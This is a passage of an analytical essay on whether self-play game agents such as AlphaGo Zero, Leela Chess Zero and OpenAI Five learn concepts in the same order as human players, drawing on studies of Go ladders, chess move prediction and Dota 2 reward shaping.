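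The training games may also contain too few useful examples. Good players rarely play a ladder to the end, because one of them can see that it will fail. Du found that the network's judgement was much worse when more of the ladder was already on the board, and attributed this to how rarely long ladders appear in training. In self-play, both sides may misread the same ladder, so they learn little from the result.

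Scarce examples could explain why different programs made opposite mistakes. One strong amateur in xela's discussion recalled that Leela Zero tended to play as if ladders worked, while ELF OpenGo tended to play as if they didn't. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum discussion started by MikeKyle, another player said that Leela Zero's tendency had alternated, probably depending on whether recent training games contained more successful or failed ladders. Although these are recollections rather than measurements, they fit a network that has learned a general expectation about ladders without learning to tell which ones work.

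Researchers could test this explanation by starting some self-play games from ladder positions. If the program learns ladders late mainly because it sees too few of them, this should make it learn them much earlier. If the network mainly memorises cases, it should improve on ladders like those in training but still fail when the ladder breaker is somewhere new.

Another possible cause is that the search stops before the ladder ends, so the program can't learn the result from it. More simulations should then reduce mistakes, and in ELF OpenGo they did, but some mistakes remained. Network 45 still rejected the working ladder after a million simulations because it spent nearly all of them on a different move.

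These explanations are compatible. A convolutional network can represent the calculations needed to judge a ladder, but it has to learn a long chain of them from few examples, and getting only part of the chain right earns little reward.

### How people extend the rule

People can learn ladders from a few examples because every step repeats the one before. Someone who understands the first two steps can trace the same zigzag across the board in their head, in any direction, until it meets a stone or the edge. They also have to follow only one line of play, which helps because people can't consider many at once.

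In the discussion that MikeKyle started, John Fairbairn said that people don't read out most ladders and instead use a shortcut called the "rule of six". The rule is that stones outside a diagonal band six points wide along the ladder's path don't normally affect the result. Another player, ranked 4 dan, replied that he didn't use the rule and wasn't sure what it was.

A convolutional network can't repeat a step this way. It applies the same filters at every point on the board, but each layer has its own filters, so training has to build the successive steps into different layers. Du also found that Leela Zero had separate mechanisms for ladders running in different directions, whereas a person who has learned one direction can rotate the pattern.

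This difference makes ladders easy to teach early, but it doesn't show that people would discover them early without a teacher. The gap between people and programs could also come partly from holding programs to a stricter standard for knowing ladders. A beginner who can explain the zigzag may still misread a long one on a crowded board, whereas Tian and colleagues tested whether the program chose the right move in difficult positions.

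### Ladder inputs and newer networks

Earlier versions of AlphaGo didn't have to learn ladders from the stones alone. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain that those versions also received a few hand-designed features. According to a participant in MikeKyle's discussion, two of these features identified ladders. AlphaGo Zero dropped them to show that a program could play at the highest level without such help, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did the same.

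KataGo, a later open-source program, brought ladder inputs back. It still starts from random play, but its network also receives information that ordinary code works out from the board (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). One input marks moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Others mark stones that a ladder can capture now, or could have captured one or two turns earlier. Because the code finds the ladders and the network only has to learn how to use the results, when KataGo learns ladders can't be compared directly with when AlphaGo Zero does.

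Wu also trained a version without the special Go inputs or two minor rules for finishing games, and it needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The experiment removed all these aids together, so it doesn't show how much the ladder inputs contributed.

The inputs can make a large difference in a particular position. Dave Sigaty, another participant in xela's discussion, added a ladder breaker to the working ladder and used Leela Zero's network 266 to choose White's reply. The move it picked didn't repair the ladder, and in 1.3 million simulations it examined Black's escape only three times. A 15-block KataGo network handled the position within 252 simulations.

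More recent work has changed the network instead of its inputs. The 2025 version of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al.) compares a convolutional network with one that replaces some convolutional blocks with Transformer blocks, which let every point on the board use information directly from every other point. Both networks had ten blocks and learned from the same million games between strong human players. A probe trained to predict whether a ladder would succeed was right 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. Answers that were too uncertain counted as wrong.

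The mixed network was also much better at recognising large circular groups, another pattern that spans the board. Both results fit the architectural explanation. The two networks trained on the same games, so different examples can't explain the results. The convolutional network's poor result shows that the problem isn't unique to self-play.

But the study doesn't show whether Transformer blocks would make a self-play agent learn ladders earlier, because neither network learned by self-play and the researchers tested them only after training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's 2019 results as its example of a superhuman program mishandling ladders.

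## Whether weak checkpoints play like weak human players

Researchers give a checkpoint positions from human games and count how often it picks the move the human played. This comparison covers everything that affects a player's choices, whereas a test for ladders or king safety covers only one concept. If self-play agents developed as people do, early checkpoints should be the best predictors of weak players' moves, and later checkpoints the best predictors of stronger players' moves. In chess, however, strong checkpoints predict even weak players' moves better than weak checkpoints do. The main evidence for a resemblance is that weak checkpoints predict weak players' moves slightly better than they predict strong players' moves.

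### The Maia test

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, wanted a chess program that plays like a person of a given strength. Programmers usually weaken a chess engine by limiting how far it looks ahead, but they can also weaken a self-play engine by stopping its training early. The researchers tested whether either method makes an engine's moves more human.

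The researchers took games from Lichess, a free chess website where the mean rating was 1525, and made nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each set started with 10,000 games. They dropped the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per set.

"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" tested eight checkpoints of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, and 15 versions of Stockfish limited to search depths of 1 to 15. It also introduced Maia, a set of nine networks with AlphaZero's general design. Each network learned to predict the moves in 12 million human games from a single rating band. Maia chooses its moves without search because search made its predictions worse.

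The table shows the band each program predicted best and its move-matching accuracy in that band, meaning the share of positions where it picked the human's move. The numbers after "Leela" are the project's internal ratings for its checkpoints.

| Program | Rating band it predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% |
| Leela 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
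| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Leela checkpoint predicted the moves of players at every level almost equally well. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Leela 1000 never matched more than 26.3%, so it predicted the 1100-rated players much worse than Leela 2700 did. Leela 1000 was still far from random, since choosing at random among 30 legal moves would match about 3% of the time.

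Limiting Stockfish's search didn't make it play like a weak human either. Every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and the version limited to depth 5 matched fewer human moves than the one limited to depth 1.

Every Maia network predicted human moves more accurately than every Leela checkpoint in all nine rating bands, and each was most accurate on players close to the level it had trained on, usually one band higher. Leela's poor match with weak players therefore can't be explained by their moves being too erratic to predict.

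### Why strength helps to predict weak players

Players of every level try to find good moves, and often the good move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. A strong engine chooses the same move as a weak player whenever the weak player gets it right.

A weak engine has to make the same mistakes as the player, which is much harder. Suppose a player finds the best move in 40% of positions. A perfect engine would then match 40% of the player's moves. A checkpoint as strong as the player also finds the best move in 40% of positions, but if its successes are independent of the player's, both find it in only 16%. Both make mistakes in another 36%, and if they choose the same wrong move in a tenth of those, the checkpoint matches 19.6% of the player's moves in total. To match more moves than the perfect engine, the checkpoint would have to make mistakes in mostly the same positions as the player,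 and often the same mistakes.

The result is therefore strong evidence against a close resemblance between weak checkpoints and weak players, but not against a loose one. Even a human might fail this test. Suppose half of all 1100-rated players would choose one move in a position, 30% another and 20% a third. A program that always predicts the most popular move is right 50% of the time, while one randomly chosen player matches another with a probability of only

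0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Maia learned the most popular moves of a whole rating band, whereas a checkpoint is more like a single player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg didn't measure how well one weak player's moves predict another's, so it is unclear how far the weak checkpoints fall short of a human by that measure.

### A slight lean towards weak players

The bands that Leela's checkpoints predicted best are in the order we would expect from recapitulation. The three weakest checkpoints in the table best predicted the moves of the weakest players, and the strongest did best on the strongest players. However, the differences between bands were small, and each band was tested on different positions, so weak players' games might simply contain more positions where a crude program can guess the move.

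McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also measured how often pairs of programs chose the same move across all the test positions. This is a better comparison because Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 can stand in for weak and strong players in the same positions.

| Checkpoint | Agreement with Maia 1100 | Agreement with Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 32% | 28% |
| Leela 1600 | 39% | 36% |
| Leela 2200 | 48% | 45% |
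| Leela 3200 | 57% | 63% |

The weak checkpoints still agree more with the weak players than with the strong ones, by three or four points, while the strongest checkpoint agrees more with the strong players, by six. Weakness alone probably wouldn't produce this pattern. If Leela 1000 found some good moves and otherwise erred at random, it should agree slightly more with Maia 1900, which presumably plays more good moves. Weak checkpoints and weak players seem to share some choices that stronger players avoid. Greedy captures are a plausible example, since AlphaZero's evaluation came to depend on material before most other things, but the researchers didn't sort the shared moves by type.

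This tendency is small compared with how much Leela's play changed during training. Leela 1000 and Leela 3200 agreed on only 28% of moves, while Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 agreed on 65%. Leela 1000 also agreed with Leela 1600 on 44% of moves, more than it did with any Maia network.

### Ratings and learning

Leela's internal ratings order its checkpoints but are not comparable to Lichess ratings. Leela 1000 may be much weaker than an 1100-rated human, or it may be weak in different ways. About 5% of Lichess players had ratings below 1000, and the nine test sets excluded them, so the players most like an early checkpoint may be missing from the data.

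Researchers could rate Leela's checkpoints on the human scale by having them play people, then compare each checkpoint with people of the same strength. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) used games against people to test Allie, a program that learned from 91 million human games. Versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The best version's rating differed from its opponents' by only 49 points on average, across levels from beginner to expert.

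Lichess ratings also measure skill at one moment, not how players learn. Some 1100-rated players have played for years without improving, and today's 1900-rated players may have made different mistakes when they were rated 1100. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) tracks how people's decisions change over repeated games, but it compares them with language-model agents and leaves out reinforcement-learning agents, which include self-play programs.

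### Maia-2 and a second test of Leela

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine Maia networks with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. They compared it with three Leela networks on games from the month used in the 2020 test, grouping the players into three levels.

| Program | Players up to 1600 | Players from 1600 to 2000 | Players over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
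| Leela 1500 | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Leela 2200 | 39.8% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| Leela 3200 | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

In these results, all three Leela networks predicted the strongest group of players about seven or eight points better than the weakest, so the earlier tendency to predict weak players better does not appear. The network with the lowest label showed the largest difference. Strong checkpoints also no longer have an advantage over weak ones, since the three networks differ by less than a point on the weakest players.

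The two studies are hard to reconcile. Leela 2200 never scored above 37.1% in 2020, but a network with the same label scored at least 39.8% on every group in 2024. The networks or their settings probably differed, and Tang and colleagues don't explain what the labels mean. If the three networks were close in strength, comparing them can't show whether weak checkpoints play like weak humans. If they differed as much as their labels suggest, the lean in the 2020 data may depend on how the researchers ran Leela. Either way, the studies give little support to the idea that checkpoints pass through human levels of play.

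Maia-2's predictions also show why average accuracy is a coarse measure of whether a checkpoint plays like weak or strong humans. When Tang and colleagues changed only the rating of the player to move, the predicted move changed in at most 22% of positions. In the rest, by Maia-2's estimate, weak and strong players most often choose the same move, so these positions can't show which group a checkpoint resembles more.

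The original Maia networks don't improve as consistently from one rating to the next as human players should. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 27% of positions for Maia-2, but in only about 1% for the nine original networks. In one puzzle, Maia 1100 found a checkmate in one move that Maia 1700 missed. A comparison between a checkpoint and one of the original networks could therefore reflect quirks of that network as well as real features of play at that level.

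### Better predictors of human moves

Newer programs predict human moves more accurately and give researchers a better standard for testing checkpoints. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matched 57.1% of moves in a test set of 884,049 positions from fast online games. On the same positions, Allie without search matched 55.7%, Maia-2 matched 52.0%, and the original Maia networks matched 51.6% when the researchers used the network closest to each player's rating.

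Monroe and colleagues also trained a version of Leela with Maia-3's architecture on Leela's self-play games. Without search, it reached a rating of about 2,400 in a tournament between programs. The same kind of network can learn to imitate people or to play very strongly, depending largely on which games it learns from. Leela's design is therefore less likely to be the reason its checkpoints don't resemble weak humans.

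The clock and the earlier moves of a game help predict a human player's next move. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses both. It matched 55.2% of human moves, compared with 47.6% for a basic version given only the position. A person short of time may play a move they would otherwise reject, but self-play agents such as AlphaZero have no comparable pressure during training.

Individual players also differ. With only 20 games from a new player, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) improved predictions of that player's moves by 1.9 percentage points. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for missing how human decisions naturally vary. A program that always predicts the most common mistake can score well even though no real player makes every common mistake.

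Similar tests should now be possible in Go. According to *Matilda* (2026), KataGo has a human-imitation network that predicts moves for players of a given strength and era. Researchers could compare this network with self-play checkpoints to find which rank of player each checkpoint most resembles and, separately, which period of Go history. This would test the individual and historical orders in the same game.

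### Whether the mistakes are alike

One person who played against Allie liked its "human mistakes" and contrasted them with the "absurd mistakes" of Stockfish at its lowest level. This is only one opinion, from a player who knew Allie was a program, but it fits the measurements. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every Maia network predicted human moves better than every Leela checkpoint at almost every level of move quality, including blunders. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points.

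A fairer test of the checkpoints would use only positions in which weak and strong players choose differently. Jiao and colleagues have collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Researchers could test Leela's checkpoints on these positions and record which wrong moves they choose. A strong checkpoint would lose its usual advantage because it would seldom play the weak players' move. If early checkpoints repeatedly chose Maia-2's blunder over the many other bad moves, they would resemble weak players in a way that average accuracy doesn't show.

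The same collection could also be used to compare the kinds of mistake that early checkpoints and weak human players make. In 93.6% of the positions, Maia-2's stronger move deals with at least one of the 172 probed concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, that its weak move fails to deal with. An early checkpoint's moves might fail to deal with the same threats, or they might deal with them but go wrong over something no human would consider.

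Even identical blunders could have different causes. Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings although it still represents the relevant concepts, whereas an early checkpoint may not have learned them yet. Jiao and colleagues found that probes trained at one rating setting also worked well at the others, so the information stays in much the same form.

Maia-2's knowledge may vary somewhat with the rating setting, though. Tang and colleagues' probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation more accurately at higher rating settings, but their accuracy on simpler facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, did not rise. Human novices may likewise not know that a pattern is dangerous, or they may know it but fail to notice the pattern during a game.

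### Novices and agents in four-in-a-row

Researchers have directly compared human learners with self-play agents in four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a grid and each tries to line up four. In 2017, van Opheusden and colleagues had people learn the game over a few weeks by playing one another. The participants also chose between two highlighted moves and rated positions from 1 to 7. The researchers then fitted a model of how each person judged positions. The model scores a position by adding up the values of features on the board.

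In the student research poster *The student becomes the master*, Topping gave the same tasks to self-play agents at successive stages of training and fitted the same model to their answers. The model's weights varied widely between agents at each stage and did not resemble the human ones. When Topping replaced some of the agents' stored game positions with human data, the weights varied less and moved closer to the human values.

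Comparing how people and agents judge positions as they learn is closer to the right test than move matching. The agents also differ so much from one another that they can't all follow the human path, which is a problem for any claim about a common one. But the poster gives no figures for the size of the differences, and an agent might have used human features in a way that a simple sum can't capture.

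*Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero* (Lin, Lake and Ma, 2024) examined stronger agents in the same game. The eight best agents were on average 90 Elo points above the best human player, an expected score of about 63% against that player. A probe found that the network had learned to represent three in a row, but did not find two in a row, a simpler pattern that people use to judge positions. An ordering of the network's concepts would therefore have to put two in a row after three in a row or leave it out, although a beginner building a line has to make two before three.

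Lin and colleagues then gave the agents 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves. The agents missed the win in 45% of them, sometimes because they blocked the opponent instead of building their own threats. Adding human features, including two in a row, to the agents' policy and value outputs improved their accuracy by 13%. This suggests that lacking these features had hurt the agents' play, at least on the puzzles.

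The failure rate is uncertain. Another version of the study, *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, gives it as 93% and reports a 15% improvement from the human features. Neither version reports how often people fail the same puzzles, so the agents' mistakes could be common among human players too. To find out, researchers would need to give the puzzles to novices as they learn and to agents throughout training, and compare which wins each group misses.

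## OpenAI Five and the way humans learned Dota 2

According to OpenAI, its agent OpenAI Five began learning the team video game Dota 2 by wandering around the map, then picked up the basics and later learned to attack as a team. Human players improve in a broadly similar order. But OpenAI rewarded the agent for many of the things beginners try to do, and changed both the rewards and the game during training, so the engineers may have determined much of the order.

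### The game and the agent

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, whose bases are in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, or hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Towers defend the lanes, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them. Heroes grow stronger by farming, or collecting gold and experience, mostly by killing creeps. The hero who strikes the final blow gets the creep's gold, so players practise timing that blow, a skill known as last-hitting. Each team has a safe lane, the side lane it can defend more easily. Heroes have different roles. A carry needs a lot of gold to become powerful, while supports usually leave the gold to others.

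OpenAI Five controlled its five heroes with five copies of one network, each choosing an action 7.5 times a second. It learned by making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Unlike AlphaZero, it didn't search ahead. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

OpenAI (2018) reported these stages:

| Time in training | Behaviour |
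|---|---|
| First games | Heroes walk around aimlessly |
| Several hours | Laning (holding a lane), farming and fighting over the middle lane |
| Several days | Stealing bounty runes (pick-ups that give gold), farming near the outer towers, moving heroes between lanes to gain an advantage |
| Later | Five-hero pushes, in which the whole team attacks together |

The agent played 180 years' worth of games a day. OpenAI didn't report how often the agent showed each of these behaviors or how the company decided that a concept had emerged.

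### How players climb the ranks

Teachers start in a similar place. Kotaku Australia describes how Kevin Godec, the author of a popular beginner's guide, taught Dota 2 to a StarCraft expert. His basics were game mechanics, laning, farming and choosing items. More advanced concepts included power curves, which describe how a hero's strength changes during a game.

*Skill-Based Differences in Spatio-Temporal Team Behavior in Defence of The Ancients 2* (Drachen, Yancey and colleagues, 2016) analysed 196 matches from spring 2014, divided into four skill tiers from ordinary players to professionals. Professionals moved between areas of the map most often and stayed closest together on average, while teams in the lowest tier were the most spread out. These differences fit an agent that learns first to hold a lane, then to move between lanes, and finally to attack as a group.

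But the study compared different people at one time, and its lowest tier started at a rating of 2,000. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), 15% of players had ratings below 1,500, so the study left out the weakest players. Staying together isn't a simple sign of skill either, since winning professional teams were the most spread out of all in the middle phase of matches.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019), the final account of OpenAI Five, describes nearly the opposite order. Early in training, the agent preferred large group fights to collecting resources for later. It won quickly if it got ahead, but couldn't recover if it fell behind. Later it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, and when it was losing, it avoided fights and collected resources instead.

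The match results that Berner and colleagues list fit this description. Up to August 2018, the agent's seven wins all took less than 32 minutes and its five losses all took more than 35. It won all 12 of the later matches, three of which lasted more than 38 minutes. The opponents and rules varied, so these results are only rough support.

The two accounts may cover different periods, since the 2018 post starts with the first hours of training and the 2019 paper covers a separate run that lasted months. They may also describe different skills. At one stage of the project, the agents tended to gather in a single lane and fight any opponents who came, which meant losing the resources in the other lanes. In a five-hero push, the team also gathers, but it does so to take a particular tower at the right moment. The agents could therefore have learned a crude form of group fighting early and a skilled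 form late.

Researchers could check this by applying Drachen and colleagues' measures to successive checkpoints. If the agent developed as people do, its scores on them should pass through the human tiers in order. The final agent would probably fall outside the human range, because Berner and colleagues report that it moved heroes across the map much more often than human players do.

### The professional metagame

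Five-hero pushes came late in the agent's training but early in the history of professional play. Dota 2 Wiki's *History of Competitive DotA* lists a "fast push" era in the original DotA, the fan-made game that Dota 2 is based on, before the eras of global strategy and of ganking (ambushing an enemy hero). In 2011, the team Na'Vi won the first International, Dota 2's main annual tournament. Dotabuff's *Revisiting Past Valve Events* (2016) describes heavy pushing as beating the Chinese teams' defensive style at that tournament.

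Pushing then went out of fashion and came back. According to Red Bull's *Which International Patch Produced the Best Meta*, teams focused on team fights in 2012. In 2013, some teams combined team fights with split pushing, in which one hero attacks a distant lane while the others keep the enemy busy. By 2014, the dominant strategy was the "deathball", in which all five heroes took one tower after another, and the final game of that year's International ended in 15 minutes. PC Gamer's *Dota 2’s Shanghai Major is developing an incredible meta* reports that teams at that later tournament still played fast but concentrated on attacking heroes instead of buildings.

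An agent that learns to push late therefore matches the game's history if the comparison ends in 2014, but not if it starts in 2011. The chess reply 1...e5 is just as hard to date.

Dota 2's history also reflects changes to its rules, not just what players discovered. Valve, which makes the game, regularly alters the heroes and items. It has also changed the reward for "denying" a creep, which means killing a creep on your own side before the enemy does. Opponents used to get 70% of the experience from a denied creep, until an update cut this to 25%. GosuGamers' *The International 2018 (TI8) throwback meta analysis* gives this change as one reason laning became so important in 2018. Professionals had known how to lane for years, but the update made laning well more valuable.

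Map control may be a better example of a real advance in understanding. According to Dotabuff (2022), it was a less mature idea in the early professional game, and the player AdmiralBulldog helped change that. The agent also learned its map-wide strategies after the basics, but the order of learning is known only roughly for both humans and the agent.

### Advanced strategy with average last-hitting

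In June 2018, the agent had an odd mixture of skills by human standards. OpenAI observed that it often gave up its own safe lane to take control of the enemy's, which forced the fighting onto ground that was harder for the enemy to defend. Professionals had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years. The commentator Blitz, a former professional, said he learned it after eight years of play, when Team Liquid, a leading team, told him about it.

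Blitz judged the agent's last-hitting to be only about as good as the median player's. On 15 May, the agent was evenly matched with a team of OpenAI staff at about the 46th percentile of players. By 6 June, it was beating audience members from the 90th to 99th percentiles who had never played as a team. A person with median last-hitting wouldn't normally win those games.

Self-play itself doesn't make last-hitting hard to learn. OpenAI's earlier agent for the one-on-one game, where almost everything happens in one lane, was on course for about 97 of a possible 101 last hits in ten minutes. OpenAI pointed out that in the team game, gaining control of the map often means giving up gold in the short term. An agent can therefore do well with mediocre last-hitting if it makes up for it elsewhere.

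The safe-lane tactic may also be easier for the agent to discover than for human players. Five people have to agree to give up a lane, and they may face criticism if the plan fails. OpenAI Five's heroes all use the same network and have no conventions to overcome. This could explain why the agent learned this cooperative tactic so early compared with a mechanical skill that one person can practise alone.

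The agent also gave its supports a lot of gold and experience early in the game, contrary to normal practice in 2018. This made the team's damage peak sooner, so it could press an early advantage. Human teams had tried something similar. *Strategy over Skill*, Ver's article on Alliance, which won the 2013 International, describes a support who found farm even in contested lanes, and contrasts Alliance's well-levelled supports with an opponent's.

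The agent and the professionals seem to have moved in opposite directions in how they shared resources among heroes. According to Red Bull, professional strategy before the 2012 International centred on big carries, which supports helped to farm. Alliance's more even distribution of resources came later. OpenAI Five favoured supports in June 2018 and later concentrated resources on its strongest heroes. The comparison is loose because it relies on one human team and two separate training runs of the agent.

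The rules of the June 2018 matches differed from those of professional games. Both teams used the same heroes, and the agent couldn't yet deal with some central parts of the game, such as wards, which let a team see distant parts of the map. Each side also had several couriers, which bring items to heroes, instead of one. Extra couriers could make it easier to keep fighting away from the base, so the agent's aggressive style may have suited these rules better than the normal ones.

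### What the engineers built in

OpenAI Five's shaped reward paid for intermediate achievements as well as for winning. Berner and colleagues based it on actions that human players generally consider good. These are some of the values from the final version:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
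| A last hit, including its gold and experience | About 0.4 | The hero responsible |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero responsible |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero responsible |

At the start of a game, a hero earned slightly more reward from 13 last hits than from winning. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes of play, because the late game would otherwise have dominated training. Given these rewards, it isn't surprising that the agent soon learned to farm. But its last-hitting was only average, which shows that rewarding a skill doesn't guarantee mastery of it.

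OpenAI also encouraged laning directly. After seeing the agents gather in one lane, the engineers assigned each hero to a random set of lanes in each training game and penalised it for leaving them. The penalty for seven seconds in the wrong lane was slightly larger than the penalty for dying. When they later trained an agent without these assignments, it became strong almost as quickly. But that test measured strength, so it doesn't show whether laning would have appeared at the same stage without the penalty.

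Written rules determined the agent's items, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and the courier's movements. Choosing items is one of Godec's basics for beginners, but the agent didn't learn to do it, so it can't be placed in the agent's order of learning. In training, the engineers varied the items at random, partly using data on what people usually buy, which was the only human game data in the system.

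The engineers also made the agent value distant rewards more as training went on. It multiplied each future reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step of 0.133 seconds until the reward arrived. The half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half as much, is

half-life = 0.133 × ln(0.5) / ln(γ) seconds

During training, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of future rewards from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Suppose a team stops farming to attack a tower that will fall three minutes later. The reward for the tower would count for about 7% of its value at the start of training and about two-thirds by the end. This change alone could lead an agent to learn farming before pushing.

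A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how much the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

If one hero collects 100 gold, a reward of 0.6, and its teammates get nothing, that hero keeps the full 0.6 when τ = 0, while all five heroes receive 0.12 when τ = 1. OpenAI raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. A low value made it clearer which hero's actions had earned a reward, and in small experiments agents improved fastest at first with τ = 0. The schedule therefore encouraged the agent to learn individual skills first and cooperation later, as many human players do.

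Higher team spirit could also explain why the agent stopped giving its supports so much gold, though nobody appears to have tested this. A support gains nothing directly by leaving gold to a carry when τ = 0, but when τ = 1 the immediate reward is the same whoever collects the gold, so it makes sense to give it to the hero who will use it best.

These settings didn't fully determine the order. The final run also began with low team spirit and a short half-life, which should have favoured farming and individual skill, but its early versions tended to fight in groups.

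### Training on wins alone

OpenAI trained an agent for the one-on-one game only on wins and losses, which is the most direct way to find out how much the other rewards, called shaped rewards, matter. The agent learned about ten times more slowly without them and stopped improving for a while midway through training. It reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a scale similar to Elo, while the best agent with shaped rewards reached 90. A rating of 70 was about the level of semi-professionals.

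Berner and colleagues later ran a small experiment of the same kind in the team game. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155, while a hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 105. The agent learned much more slowly than one with shaped rewards. The researchers noticed that it played less well at the start of games but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

A person who learns laning and farming first would tend to have the opposite strengths. When winning is the only reward, the agent gets the clearest feedback on the last fights of a game, whereas a last hit in the second minute may affect the result only slightly. Shaped rewards could therefore have made the agent learn in a more human order by focusing it on the early game. But the researchers also made the agent value distant rewards much more in this experiment, so the choice of rewards may not be the only cause.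 They judged the agent's strengths by watching games and didn't establish when it learned each skill.

Agents can learn some human techniques without being rewarded for them specifically. Players sometimes stand in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the fighting happens closer to their own tower. OpenAI rewarded its one-on-one agent for doing this, but a two-on-two agent learned it without that reward after someone left it training over a holiday. This example doesn't settle whether human-like intermediate goals generally lead agents to learn in a human-like order.

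### Changes to the game and the network

The final version of OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and the game and the network kept changing during that time. Berner and colleagues made more than 20 major changes using a method they called surgery, which let them alter a trained network without starting again. To give the network new information, for example, they added connections with weights of zero. The network then played exactly as before, and training could gradually strengthen the connections that proved useful.

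Because of surgery, a skill may have appeared when it did only because the engineers had just made it possible. On 3 October 2018, the agent began receiving the reappearance times of Roshan, a powerful monster that teams fight for valuable rewards. An agent that began timing its attacks on Roshan that month might have learned to do so months earlier if it had had the same information. Similarly, the agent gained control of buyback, which lets a dead hero pay to return at once, only on 14 December.

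The engineers started with a simple system and added complexity, as engineers usually do, and didn't intend these additions as a course of lessons. The result may still have resembled a human course, since once the agent was strong, they added some features that they expected to matter only to skilled players. Valve also released three major updates to the game during the run, so later versions of the agent were learning a slightly different game.

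An early lesson can also block a later one. Early in training, agents always lost to Roshan, so they learned never to approach it, and they kept avoiding it after they had become strong enough to win. The engineers solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in training games, sometimes very little. Human beginners learn to avoid Roshan too, but other players can explain when to try.

A second agent, Rerun, provides cleaner evidence. Berner and colleagues trained it from scratch in two months using the final version of the game and the network, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks to predict coming events from the agent's internal activity. Predictions of which buildings its own team would destroy peaked by version 10,000, while predictions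 of the enemy's successes kept improving until version 56,000, at the end of training.

The engineers didn't start changing Rerun's team spirit or other main settings until version 15,000, so those changes can't explain why the first kind of prediction peaked so early. A more likely reason is that the agent controls its own attacks but has to infer the enemy's. Human players may also plan their own attacks before they can anticipate their opponents', but Raiman and colleagues didn't test people.

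Rerun also learned worse when the Divine Rapier was available from the start. The Rapier is a powerful weapon that a hero drops on dying, and an enemy can pick it up. The original agent could buy it only from November 2018, after team spirit had reached 1, and the engineers noticed no harm. Rerun's rating fell when it began using the Rapier, but Rerun kept improving when the engineers banned the item. Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards too unpredictable for an agent whose heroes didn't yet share them fully. If so, whether an agent can learn to use an item may depend on how fully its heroes share rewards when the item first becomes available.

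## Tree search as a substitute for learned tactics

Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaZero-type agents search ahead before every move, so they can play a tactic that their network would miss on its own. Training then adjusts the network's policy towards the search's choices, and the network gradually learns to find the tactic without searching. Tactics that a short search can find should therefore come early in the agent's learning, whether or not people learn them early.

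### How search finds a capture

Suppose White can capture an undefended rook, but the policy gives this move a probability of only 0.01. White's other 29 legal moves share the remaining 0.99 equally, and the network values the resulting positions at 0. The search runs 800 simulations with c_puct set to 1.5.

1. Every move starts with Q = 0, so the exploration bonus alone decides what the search tries. Each of the other 29 moves gets three visits before the capture has the largest bonus.
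2. On simulation 88, the search tries the capture. The network has learned that an extra rook is an advantage, and it values the new position at 0.5.
3. The bonus for the other moves keeps growing but reaches only about 0.36 by the last simulation. If the capture's value holds up, it therefore gets all the remaining visits.

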